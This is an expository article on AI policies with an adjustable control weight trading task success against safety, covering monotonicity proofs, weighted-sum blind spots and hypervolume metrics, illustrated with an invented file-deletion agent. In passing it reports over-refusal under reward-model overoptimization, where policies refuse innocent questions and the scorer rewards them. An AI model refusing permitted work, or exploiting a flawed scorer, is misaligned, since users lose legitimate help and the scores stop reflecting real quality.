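# Testing whether an adjustable AI policy's tradeoff curve is reliable and monotone

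## Policies with a control weight, and what their tradeoff curve promises

An adjustable AI policy is an AI system with a number that its operator can change after training to trade one goal against another. Usually one goal is success at a task and the other is safety or compliance with a set of rules. Changing the number moves the system between doing whatever gets the task done and holding back wherever harm is possible. Developers usually present such a system with a tradeoff curve, which plots its score on each goal as the number changes. An operator who picks a value from that curve relies on several assumptions, each of which can fail separately.

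The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error with numerical feedback. A policy is the system's rule for acting, which gives a probability to each available action in every situation. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one), so the model itself is a policy. A reward is a number that grades an action or a finished response, and training changes the policy to earn more reward. An objective is one thing people want from the policy, graded by its own reward. With several objectives, the feedback is a list of numbers, and the policy's score is a list of the average total reward it earns on each objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose managers want electricity,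 water for irrigation and no floods.

Lists of scores don't come ranked. A policy with more electricity and more floods is neither better nor worse than its rival until somebody decides how much a flood matters. The usual way out is scalarization, which combines the objectives into one number to maximize, mostly by a weighted sum. For two objectives a single control weight w, between 0 and 1, is enough:

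combined score = (1 − w) × task success + w × safety

At w = 0 only task success counts, and at w = 1 only safety does. Engineers usually fix w before training, look at the result and try again, which Hayes and colleagues call a "semi-blind manual process". This also leaves engineers to settle tradeoffs that belong to the people who run the system, such as the operators of a hydroelectric reservoir. An adjustable policy lets users choose w when they use the system. But Hayes and colleagues also warn that outcomes may respond to the weights in a non-linear way, so doubling the reward for electricity may not double the electricity produced. Someone therefore has to measure what each value of w delivers.

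### Four ways to build one

The simplest method is to train a separate policy for each weight. Each run maximizes the weighted sum at its own w, and the operator changes the setting by loading another model. Every setting gets a full course of training, but this takes much more compute. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) used 101.94 GPU hours to train separate policies for eleven settings on a task that trades off harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 8.95 for a single policy that covers all eleven.

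Merging needs only one training run per objective. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) starts every run from the same pretrained model, then averages the resulting models' parameters (the numbers inside the network) in proportion to the control weight. In its summarization tests, the merged models traced nearly the same tradeoffs as separate runs did. But the merged models are not themselves trained, so their quality depends on the empirical finding that averaging the parameters of models with a common origin gives scores at least as good as the average of those models' scores.

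A developer can also write the weight into the prompt. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, put a marker for each objective and its weight in front of the user's text, while Lee and colleagues use plain English: "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, the weight changes from prompt to prompt, and the reward changes with it. The control comes from this training, since the same plain-English instructions barely changed the responses of a model without it.

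The last method uses adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a large model whose own parameters stay frozen. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, train one adapter per objective and add them to each layer in the proportions the operator asks for:

W(λ) = W₀ + (α/r) × (λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂)

Here W₀ is the frozen layer, each product BA is one adapter, λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the two objectives, and α/r is a constant that scales both adapters. Unlike in merging, the adapters train together, in the same mixtures that the operator will later select. One run of 32,000 responses covers any weight, whereas five separate runs used 160,000 responses to cover five weights.

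Prompting and adapter mixtures both produce a conditioned policy, a single trained policy that takes the control weight as an input. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) divides existing methods into those that condition through the prompt and those that condition through the parameters. Conditioning requires training only one policy and lets the operator choose any weight, but the policy has to learn to respond to that weight, and it may learn this badly or hardly at all. Separate training runs avoid this failure because each weight shapes the reward its model is trained on.

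The control weight can also mean different things in different systems. Lee and colleagues use it as a multiplier in the weighted sum. So do He and colleagues, but they also treat it as a target and penalize the policy when its average reward scores are too far from the weights. A safety weight of 0.8 therefore describes the relative importance of safety in the first system, while in the second it also describes a target level of safety. Two developers' curves can thus have the same axis label and still not be comparable point by point.

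### One request, four behaviors

An example will make the rest easier to follow. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studies language models that act through simulated tools, on requests that are legitimate but risky. In one of them a user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to delete files and free as much space as possible. Suppose an agent has four ways of handling this, with invented scores from 0 to 1:

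| Behavior | What the agent does | Task success | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deletes every large file at once | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | Clears caches and old downloads without asking | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | Lists candidates and deletes only what the user approves | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| D | Reports what takes up space and deletes nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 |

An operator who turns the control weight on safety from 0 to 1 expects the agent to start at A, pass through B and C, and finish at D. Each step should give up some task success for more safety. Raising the weight should never move the agent backwards, so if B is still too reckless, a higher weight should lead to C or D, not A.

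### The front and the curve

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of points that no other available point dominates. (*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the undominated policies the Pareto set and uses "Pareto front" only for their scores.) All four behaviors in the table are on the front. An agent at (0.5, 0.6) would not be, because C scores higher on both objectives.

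That definition depends on which policies are available. Plaut notes that an agent which first gathers information with its tools, and then offers the user clear options, usually gets full marks for safety and high marks for helpfulness. If such a behavior scored (0.8, 0.9) on the invented scale, it would dominate B, C and D, and most of the tradeoff would disappear. Nobody knows the true front for real models, so Rame and colleagues define theirs as the best that one training procedure can reach. A published front is evidence about a particular training procedure, and a better procedure may show that some of the sacrifices on that front were unnecessary.

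The front is an unordered set of points and doesn't include the control weights that produced them. The tradeoff curve lists the scores in order of control weight. Two agents can therefore have the same front but different curves. For example, as the weight rises through 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, one agent might produce A, B, C and D, and the other C, A, D and B. Any grade that depends only on the points is the same for both, including the most common one, hypervolume, which measures how much of the score space the points dominate. Yet the second agent is close to useless as an adjustable system. Its safety scores are 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 as the weight rises, with two reversals, so an operator who sets the weight to 1 for maximum safety gets B, which scores 0.5, instead of D, which scores 0.9.

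de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, make the same separation formally. They treat the mapping from weights to scores as an object in its own right, and use "controllability" for how far a change in the weight brings the desired change in behavior.

Even perfect training does not guarantee that the points fall in order. At w = 0.5, behaviors B and C both have a combined score of 0.65, so the weighted sum favors neither, and a small change in the weight can switch the result from one to the other. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, identify this ambiguity as a general weakness of weighted sums and prove that a different scalarization gives each weight exactly one best point, at least in problems with finitely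 many states and actions. The problem also appears in practice. He et al. used a toy game in which a fisherman either fishes or gathers wood, and trained a separate policy at each of nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9. One objective often crowded out the other, so the policies did not form nine graded compromises.

### Four claims in one plot

Anyone who publishes a tradeoff curve for others to use makes four claims. The first, coverage, is that the settings reach the tradeoffs people will want. The second, direction, is that putting more weight on an objective never lowers its score. The third, transfer, is that the first two claims also hold for prompts, tasks and environments outside the test. The fourth, meaning, is that the scores measure what their names suggest.

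A curve can look very good on coverage and direction. Karouzos and Aletras trained one model to solve math problems while obeying instructions about format and wording. Over eleven settings, its accuracy rose from 0.470 to 0.953 while its compliance fell from 0.978 to 0.745. Neither measure reversed direction, and no setting dominated another. This is about what the operator in the file-deletion example hopes for, but success on one claim is not evidence of success on the rest.

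A policy can move in the right direction as its weight changes and still cover little of the tradeoff. He et al. compared their method with Rewarded Soups, the merging method described above, on humor against helpfulness. They measured order with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that reaches 1 when two orderings agree completely, and both methods scored 1.00. But the merged models' points lay closer together and dominated much less of the score space, with a hypervolume of 6.100 against 14.176. (The tau here ranks the balance between the two rewards, so it doesn't strictly establish that each reward rose with its own weight.) In the example, this is an agent whose settings all produce slightly different versions of B, so the operator can trust which way it will move but has little to choose from.

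The reverse case is more worrying because the usual metrics don't reveal it. In a multiplayer battle game, de las Heras Molins and colleagues found that an agent with no weight input got a hypervolume of 1.3302, while the agent that took the weight got 0.3651. Anyone choosing by hypervolume would have picked the system that nobody can adjust. In the game Snake, their adjustable agent reached 1.0214, but it tended to deliver less of one of its three objectives as the operator put more weight on it (the rank correlation between weight and score was −0.655). A milder version occurs in language models. Karouzos and Aletras trained a variant of their system at one fixed balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, then varied the adapter mixture. The weight had almost no effect on the variant's scores, and its span, the distance between the highest and lowest mean score on an objective, was less than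 a tenth of the full method's. It still kept 94 percent of the full method's hypervolume.

A tradeoff curve is an average, so it can fail on individual prompts even when the environment hasn't changed. On the helpfulness and harmlessness task, the mean harmlessness of one of Karouzos and Aletras's models never fell as the weight on harmlessness rose. But on one test prompt, about manipulation techniques in marketing, the harmlessness score was 7.8 with no weight on harmlessness, 5.8 at half weight and 10.6 at full weight. Moving the weight halfway toward safety therefore produced a response that the scorer rated as more harmful. This is one prompt with one response per setting, so it doesn't show how common such cases are, but it does show that a monotone average can hide a reversal on a single prompt. In a transfer test by He and colleagues, the order held at weights that were absent from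 training, which is reassuring about the gaps between settings but has no bearing on unfamiliar prompts. Moving from chat to tool use looks like a larger change. All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested on simulated tool tasks scored poorly on safety, which suggests that their developers' safety training may not carry over.

Meaning is the hardest of the four to read off a plot, since a curve with wrong scores looks exactly like a curve with right ones. In most language-model experiments the scorer is a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgments, and the policy trains against the same network that later grades it. Lee and colleagues took responses from several methods and scored them again with reward models that had played no part in training. One method, which fits a model to target reward values by imitation, had produced a reasonable front under the original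 scorers, and under the new ones its front collapsed. They also found a flaw that affected every method on one dataset. At settings heavy on harmlessness, the policies refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, and the original reward model paid them for it while the new one penalized the same refusals. (When training pushes this far enough that the learned score climbs while real quality falls, the name for it is overoptimization.)

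Such a scorer would give behavior D its 0.9 whether or not there was any danger to avoid. Doing nothing can also be harmful. Another of Plaut's test requests is for the agent to send a firefighting unit to a burning building, and Plaut remarks that refusing could be among the least safe responses.

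## What theory guarantees about the effect of the weight

Theory is most informative about direction, the claim that more weight on an objective never lowers its score. For policies that maximize a weighted sum of scores exactly, this is a theorem with a very short proof. But training only gets close to the maximum, and some adjustable systems don't maximize a weighted sum at all, so the practical question is how much of the theorem still holds in these cases.

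### Exact maximizers never lose safety

The proof is easiest with the weight on task success fixed at 1. The policy then maximizes T + λS, where T is its average task success, S is its average safety score and λ is the weight on safety. This is equivalent to maximizing the earlier weighted sum, (1 − w)T + wS. Dividing that sum by 1 − w gives T + λS with λ = w/(1 − w), and dividing every policy's score by the same positive number doesn't change which policy scores highest.

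Take a weight λ and a larger weight λ′. Suppose a policy with scores T and S is best at λ, and a policy with scores T′ and S′ is best at λ′. Each one beats or ties the other at its own weight:

T + λS ≥ T′ + λS′

T′ + λ′S′ ≥ T + λ′S

Add the inequalities. T and T′ cancel, which leaves

(λ′ − λ)(S′ − S) ≥ 0

Since λ′ is larger than λ, S′ is at least S. Task success can't rise, because the inequality at λ rearranges to T − T′ ≥ λ(S′ − S), and the right-hand side is never negative.

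This result does not depend on what a policy is. In *Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals*, Fornasier, Klemenc and Scagliotti (2024) prove the same lemma for minimization, with the signs reversed, over a set with no assumed structure, and they note that the lemma is older than their paper. So the network can have any architecture and the rewards can have any shape. But both policies must be available at both weights, and T and S must be the exact quantities that training maximizes. If S comes from a reward model, the result applies to the reward model's score and not to safety itself.

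*Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) assigns a multiplier to each limited resource and maximizes output minus the sum of the resources used, each weighted by its multiplier. *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) restates the main theorem. Applied to an AI policy, the theorem implies that a policy that exactly maximizes T + λS has the highest task success of all policies that are at least as safe.

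### Near misses and the size of a reversal

Now suppose the policies miss the maximum, by at most ε at λ and at most ε′ at λ′. The inequalities loosen by those amounts:

T + λS ≥ T′ + λS′ − ε

T′ + λ′S′ ≥ T + λ′S − ε′

Adding them gives

S′ ≥ S − (ε + ε′)/(λ′ − λ)

Safety can therefore fall by up to (ε + ε′)/(λ′ − λ) when its weight rises from λ to λ′. If both errors, ε and ε′, are 0.01 and the weight rises by 0.1, safety can fall by up to 0.2, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Fornasier and colleagues add the same kind of error pair, but for approximate solutions that keep improving, so their errors vanish in the limit, while a trained policy's errors do not.

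The file-deletion agent's safety score can drop by that much. At λ = 0.95, behavior B (clearing caches without asking) has a combined score of 1.275 and C (asking for approval) has 1.265. At λ = 1.05, B has 1.325 and C has 1.335. An agent that picks C at the lower weight and B at the higher one falls only 0.01 short of the maximum each time, which a developer watching only the combined score would hardly notice. Yet its safety score drops from 0.7 to 0.5.

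The step size is in the denominator, so errors can most easily reverse the order of results at closely spaced settings. Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, the same errors allow a fall of at most 0.01. Making the slider finer does not give the operator more control. An evaluator who tests fifty neighboring settings should expect more reversals than one who tests five, even from the same policy.

On the w scale, the position of the step matters too. If ε and ε′ are errors in (1 − w)T + wS, the largest possible fall in safety is

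[ε(1 − w′) + ε′(1 − w)]/(w′ − w)

With errors of 0.01 and a step of 0.1, safety can drop by at most 0.19 between w = 0 and w = 0.1, but only by 0.01 between w = 0.9 and w = 1. At low weights, safety contributes little to the combined score, so a policy can lose a lot of it without lowering that score much. The bound on task success is loosest at high weights, where task success contributes little.

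Lee and colleagues come closest to establishing how large ε is for a real conditioned policy. Their proposition concerns MAESTRO, their method of training one policy while an adversary shifts the training weights toward those the policy handles worst. It assumes that a single set of parameters comes within ε of the best achievable weighted score at every weight. The policy is then within ε of the best possible worst case, whatever collection of weight distributions the adversary may choose from. And at any setting where every objective has positive weight, the policy nearly maximizes a weighted sum whose exact maximizers are all Pareto-optimal. The proposition doesn't cover order, but the loosened inequalities need the same assumption, so the assumption also limits the size of a reversal.

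This assumption is hard to check. Lee and colleagues propose comparing the conditioned policy with separately trained policies over a grid of weights, and they note that the largest gap found is only a lower bound on ε. The separate policies may be suboptimal, and the gap may be larger between grid points. So a measured gap of 0.01 does not give an operator a guaranteed limit on reversals.

Another of their results shows why the errors may be concentrated at a few settings. If a change to the policy gains Δ at 90 percent of the training weights and loses Δ at the other 10 percent, the average improves by 0.8Δ, so training on the average favors the change despite the loss at the rarer weights.

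### Several weights, and a penalty for drift

With more than two objectives, write v for the list of scores and w for the list of weights, and let w·v mean the sum of each weight times its score. The same addition gives

(w′ − w)·(v′ − v) ≥ 0

If only one weight is raised and the others stay fixed, only one term is left, so performance on that objective can't get worse. But developers usually make the weights sum to 1, so raising one means lowering others. The guarantee still holds with two objectives, because only the ratio of their weights matters, but with three, performance on an objective can get worse even though its weight was raised.

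With three objectives, raising the weight on safety can reduce safety. Suppose the file-deletion agent has a third objective, saving the user's time, on which A, B, C and D score 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. With weights of 0.45 on task success, 0.55 on safety and 0 on time, C has the highest weighted score, 0.655. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, B has the highest, 0.64. Safety falls from 0.7 to 0.5 even though its weight rises and the agent maximizes the weighted score perfectly both times. The guarantee holds again if the operator keeps the ratio between the other two weights fixed, which amounts to changing λ alone.

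A similar problem affects most reinforcement learning on language models, because training also subtracts a penalty P for drifting away from the starting model. The policy maximizes wS + (1 − w)T − P. Dividing by 1 − w no longer helps, since it would make the penalty grow with the weight. Adding the inequalities now shows only that

S′ − T′ ≥ S − T

As w rises, safety minus task success can't shrink, but safety itself can fall if task success falls further. Suppose a retrained model scores 0.8 on task success and 0.6 on safety with a drift penalty of 0.3, while the starting model scores 0.2 and 0.5 with no penalty. The retrained model has the higher overall score below w = 0.6 and the starting model has it above, so raising w from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers safety from 0.6 to 0.5. Retraining mainly improves task success, and at w = 0.7 that improvement has too little weight for the total gain to exceed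 the penalty.

*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) preserves the monotone order by subtracting the penalty P from each objective. Because the weights sum to 1, w(S − P) + (1 − w)(T − P) equals wS + (1 − w)T − P, the same total as before, so the theorem applies to S − P and T − P. In the example, S − P rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while S falls. A published curve of penalized scores can therefore look monotone when the curve of plain safety scores is not. A developer who wants the guarantee for S itself can maximize T + λS − P and vary only λ.

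Lee and colleagues treat the penalty as one more source of ε. For a prompt x, the policy that best balances reward against drift has a known form:

probability of response y ∝ (its probability under the starting model) × exp(w·r(x, y)/β)

Here r lists the rewards of the response and β is the strength of the penalty. The policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with the response's weighted reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model but leaves it further below the highest raw reward, and ε includes this shortfall. A small β therefore tightens the guarantee on the training scores, but it also gives the policy more freedom to exploit errors in a reward model.

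### Jumps and plateaus

A monotone curve need not be a gradual one. In the original example with two objectives, A and B tie where 0.9 + 0.2λ = 0.8 + 0.5λ, which is at λ = 1/3. B and C tie at λ = 1, and C and D at λ = 1.5. Between the ties, the best behavior doesn't change at all:

| Range of λ | Range of w | Best behavior | Task success | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 0.25 | A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
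| 1/3 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | B | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | C | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| above 1.5 | 0.6 to 1 | D | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Raising w from 0.45 to 0.65 takes the agent from clearing caches without being asked to deleting nothing. Raising it further, from 0.65 to 1, produces no visible change.

Such staircases also occur in control problems outside machine learning. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves that its two competing costs are piecewise constant in the multiplier, with one never rising and the other never falling as the multiplier increases.

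Fornasier and colleagues prove that maximizers at the same weight can have different S scores at only countably many weights, because a monotone function has at most countably many jumps. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) extend this result to any number of objectives in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*. For almost every choice of weights, all maximizers have the same score on each objective, so although many different policies may be optimal, they make the same tradeoff. This is less reassuring for trained policies, because near a jump a small error is enough to put the policy on the wrong side.

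### Tradeoffs that no weight selects

A weighted sum can also miss good tradeoffs altogether. *ParetoChat* (2026) gives the standard terms, calling an undominated point supported if it maximizes some weighted sum and unsupported if it maximizes none.

Suppose the agent has a fifth behavior, E, which clears caches on its own but asks before it touches the downloads folder. It scores 0.68 on task success and 0.6 on safety. No other behavior dominates it, and many operators would like it. Yet at λ = 1 its combined score is 1.28, while B and C each score 1.30. B also beats E at every weight below 1, and C beats it at every weight above 1, so no weight selects E.

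On a plot of task success against safety, all points with the same combined score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weight. Maximizing the score means moving this line outward until it last touches an available point. That point is always on the outer boundary of the points' convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around them. E lies inside that boundary, in a dent between B and C, so it never has the highest score, whatever the weight.

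Everett's claims for multipliers drew objections on this point in the 1960s. He had called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, though he granted that it may find none. *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”* (1965) objects that when the objective is non-convex, there may be no apparent way to combine the answers to the multiplier problems into a decent approximation, even if each problem is easy to solve. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* shows that in yes-or-no allocation problems the method finds an optimal solution only if that solution is a corner of the convex set that the constraints define. The file-deletion agent supports both sides. The weighted sum gives C, which is the best behavior with safety of at least 0.7. But an operator who asks for the most useful behavior with safety of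 at least 0.6 should get E, and the weighted sum still gives C, which has 0.08 less task success.

Randomizing removes the dent, because an agent that flips a coin between B and C averages 0.7 on task success and 0.6 on safety, which dominates E. More generally, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for one class of decision problems, the scores of all policies form a convex, flat-sided shape, and mixing two neighboring deterministic policies fills the edge between them. Brooks and Geoffrion sensibly require that random mixtures have a "legitimate and acceptable interpretation." In this example, an average safety of 0.6 means that half the users have files deleted without being asked. Lee and colleagues call it an idealization to assume that a single network can represent every such mixture.

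Another option is to change the scalarization. *SURFACE* (Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen, 2026) uses the Tchebycheff method, which picks a reference point beyond what any policy achieves and minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from it. The method can reach points in a dent. With perfect scores of 1 as the reference, and weights of 0.55 on task success and 0.45 on safety, E's largest weighted shortfall is 0.18, C's is 0.22 and B's is 0.225, so the method selects E.

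### Even weights, uneven points

Evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced tradeoffs, even on a convex front, as Das and Dennis (1997) explain in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*. At the best point for a given weight, the line of equal combined score is tangent to the front, so the weight sets the front's slope there rather than the point's position. A small change in weight therefore moves the best point a long way where the front is nearly straight, while many weights give nearly the same point where it bends sharply.

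Behavior C is the best choice only between w = 0.5 and w = 0.6, because the front has almost the same slope on both sides of it. Lee and colleagues, like Karouzos and Aletras, test eleven weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In the example, that grid includes both ends of C's range but no weight inside it, so C, the only behavior that asks the user first, would appear only if a tie were broken in its favor.

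*SURF* addresses this by spacing the weights according to distance along the front. Jiang and colleagues train at a first set of weights, measure the distances between neighboring score points, estimate what share of the front's length lies below each weight, and choose new weights that divide the length evenly. With N settings, the error in this estimate shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/N². *SURFACE* does the same for more objectives, where the floor is higher. With three objectives, it is proportional to 1/N, so doubling the number of settings only halves it.

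These proofs assume a smooth front, so they don't cover staircase-shaped ones. The remedy also has a drawback when policies are inexact, because it places weights close together where the front changes quickly, and results at neighboring weights are easiest to reverse when the weights are close. Even at w = 0.55, the middle of C's range, C leads B by only 0.02.

The fishing game in He and colleagues, where one objective often crowded out the other, shows how bad the spacing can get. Each fish and each piece of wood earns 1 point, and a simple model probably accounts for the result. Suppose the fisherman spends a share x of the time on wood, and could collect a pieces of wood or b fish by doing only one of them. The combined score is

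w·a·x + (1 − w)·b·(1 − x)

This is a straight line in x, so the best choice is all wood or all fish at every weight except w = b/(a + b), where every division of time ties. The compromises are all on the front, but they maximize the weighted sum only at that weight. He and colleagues' own model came close to the requested balances because its training also penalizes the distance between the rewards and the weights.

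### Methods outside the proof

He et al. recompute the relative importance of the weighted sum and that penalty during training. Their method therefore doesn't maximize one fixed sum, which the proof requires.

For merged models, the proof covers only the two ends, where each of the original models maximizes its own objective. Lee and colleagues observe that averaging the parameters doesn't define a return for the models in between to maximize. The model at w = 0.5 could therefore be less safe than the one at w = 0.4 even if nothing went wrong in training.

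Normalizing rewards within groups is harder to spot, because the training code still shows a weighted sum. Karouzos and Aletras sample several responses to each prompt, then subtract the group's average from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation before they apply the weights. They acknowledge that the update therefore need not optimize any fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards. If task success has standard deviation σ_T within the group and safety has σ_S, the raw rewards effectively get the weight

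λ = (w/(1 − w)) × (σ_T/σ_S)

At w = 0.5, a prompt whose responses vary three times as much in task success as in safety has λ = 3, which selects D in the example. If the responses instead vary three times as much in safety, λ = 1/3, and A and B tie. The ratio of variation in task success to variation in safety also changes as the policy changes. If it drops from 1 to 0.5 as w goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the effective λ falls from 1 to 0.75, so training puts less weight on safety even though the operator asked for more. Karouzos and Aletras found a reversal in mean helpfulness in one of their models when they tested it on helpfulness and harmlessness, though imperfect training or sampling noise could also explain it.

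## Measuring the set of tradeoffs: hypervolume and related metrics

An evaluator runs an adjustable policy at a grid of weights and gets a list of score points. Coverage is the claim that the settings reach the tradeoffs people will want, so it concerns those points as a set. Researchers usually test it with a few metrics from general optimization, each of which reduces the set to one number. Most of these metrics ignore the weights, so they can show what a policy can do, but not whether an operator can use the weights to get it to do so.

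### Hypervolume

Hypervolume, the amount of score space that a set of points dominates, depends on a reference point r. A point dominates everything below it and to its left, without limit, so the evaluator has to choose where to stop. *Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2014) requires every point in the set to dominate r. Each point p then spans a box, with r at one corner and p at the opposite one, and

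HV(P; r) = area of the union of the boxes from r to p, over all points p in P

With three or more objectives, the metric measures volume instead of area. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper by Zitzler and Thiele.

The boxes of the file-deletion agent's four behaviors overlap, so the easiest way to find their union is to cut it into vertical strips, with task success on the horizontal axis. Take r = (0, 0). Up to a task success of 0.3, D's box is the tallest, with a height of 0.9. From 0.3 to 0.6 it is C's, from 0.6 to 0.8 B's, and from 0.8 to 0.9 only A's is left:

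0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.60

Hypervolume is the standard metric because its scores are consistent with dominance. If each point in set Y has a point in set X that equals or dominates it, all of Y's boxes fit inside X's. X therefore can't score lower than Y, and it scores higher if it covers any area that Y misses. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes hypervolume as the only common metric with this guarantee. Hypervolume also counts points that no weighted sum selects. For example, behavior E from the previous section, at (0.68, 0.6), would add 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008.

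But a higher hypervolume doesn't imply dominance. A rival agent with no control weight, which always behaves the same way, might score (0.8, 0.75). Its hypervolume is 0.8 × 0.75, also 0.60. It dominates B and C but not A or D, so neither agent dominates the other, and the comparison depends on the evaluator's choices.

### The reference point can pick the winner

One of those choices is the reference point, r. The table shows both agents' hypervolumes for three reference points, and how much hypervolume the adjustable agent would lose without one of its behaviors.

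| Reference point | Adjustable agent | Fixed policy | Loss without A | Without B | Without C | Without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| (0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.75 | 1.625 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The fixed policy has the higher hypervolume with the nearest reference point and the lower hypervolume with the farthest. B and C have neighbors on both sides, so the area that each covers alone doesn't depend on the reference point r. A and D are at the ends of the front, so moving r away lengthens the strips that each covers alone. A distant reference point therefore favors agents with extreme settings.

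A near reference point does the opposite. de las Heras Molins and colleagues describe hypervolume as biased toward the middle of the score space. For example, on a straight front where task success and safety always add up to 1, a policy at (0.5, 0.5) covers an area of 0.25 measured from (0, 0), while one at (0.9, 0.1) covers 0.09, although neither dominates the other. In the table, the bias depends on the reference point r. With r at (0.2, 0.1), removing B or C reduces hypervolume three times as much as removing D, the safest behavior. With r at (−0.5, −0.5), removing D reduces it more than twice as much as removing either B or C. An operator who bought the agent for its safest setting would probably prefer the second reference point. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) studies theoretically which sets of points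 maximize hypervolume as r moves, and acknowledges that the impact of the choice is hard to understand.

An experiment by Adikari and colleagues provides a real example of the fixed policy. They trained a simulated robot arm to close a drawer with little effort. Their own method, which produces a set of six policies, averaged a hypervolume of 2.40 million. A rival method that produces a single policy averaged 2.90 million, even though it failed to close the drawer. The standard deviations across training runs were so large (0.97 and 2.05 million) that the ranking means little. Still, a reader could not tell from the hypervolumes alone that the rival method had failed at the task.

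### How researchers choose it

When the true front is unknown, a common approach is to pool the results of all the methods under comparison, keep the non-dominated points, and place r slightly beyond their nadir, the point that combines the worst score on each objective. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) gives a rule for scores that should be high:

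r = min − (max − min)/10, separately for each objective

The margin between r and the nadir matters because if r were exactly at the nadir of the file-deletion agent's front, (0.3, 0.2), the boxes of A and D would have no area, and dropping either behavior would not change the hypervolume. A point beyond r also contributes nothing.

A drawback of pooling is that r depends on which agents are in the comparison. If the pool holds only the adjustable agent and the fixed policy, the rule gives r = (0.24, 0.13), and the fixed policy has the larger hypervolume, 0.347 to 0.298. Suppose we add two trivial baselines, one that completes every task regardless of harm, at (1, 0), and one that refuses everything, at (0, 1). The rule then moves r to (−0.1, −0.1), and the adjustable agent wins by 0.79 to 0.765, even though neither it nor the fixed policy has changed. Safety researchers often include an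 always-refuse baseline, so this could happen in practice.

A reference point fixed in advance avoids the problem. Adikari and colleagues use their benchmark's reference point, which makes hypervolumes comparable between methods on the same task, but not between tasks. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report their reference point next to the results and also give hypervolumes for other reference points. On a spacecraft-landing task, they use 0 for the landing objective and −100 for the other four. Successful landings earn positive reward on the first objective and crashes earn negative reward, so a policy that mostly crashes adds nothing to the hypervolume, however little fuel it burns. A developer could set a similar minimum requirement for an AI agent by making the safety coordinate of the reference point r the lowest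 safety score anyone would accept in a deployed agent.

Ratios of hypervolumes also become hard to interpret when there are many objectives. Park and Sung trained a traffic-light controller with sixteen objectives, one for the waiting time in each lane, and report a hypervolume 37.9 times that of the base algorithm. A sixteen-dimensional box becomes 37.9 times as large when each edge grows by only about 25.5 percent, so the improvement in traffic may be substantial but is much smaller than the ratio suggests.

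### Units and scales

Measuring safety from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every hypervolume by 100, if the evaluator also converts r. The ranking of agents stays the same.

Stretching the scale unevenly can change the ranking. Suppose the evaluator squares every safety score, which keeps all behaviors in the same order. With the reference point at (0, 0), the adjustable agent has a hypervolume of 0.444 and the fixed policy 0.450. If the evaluator takes square roots instead, the hypervolumes are 0.722 and 0.693, so the adjustable agent ranks higher. This is a serious problem for language models because a reward model's scores have no natural unit, so we can't tell whether going from 1 to 2 is as large an improvement as going from 2 to 3.

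Other metrics change even when an objective is only multiplied by a constant. In the multiplayer battle game that de las Heras Molins and colleagues use, destroying a tower earns 4.53 and gaining experience earns 0.00169, so without a correction towers could outweigh all the other objectives. Before computing hypervolume and sparsity, they rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1 across all the algorithms in the comparison. This removes the units problem, but the range again depends on which algorithms are compared.

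### Sparsity and other measures of spread

Sparsity measures the gaps between neighboring points. The evaluator sorts the N non-dominated scores on each objective separately, squares the gap between each score and the next, adds up the squares over all objectives, and divides by N − 1:

SP(P) = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ over objectives Σ over neighbors (gap)²

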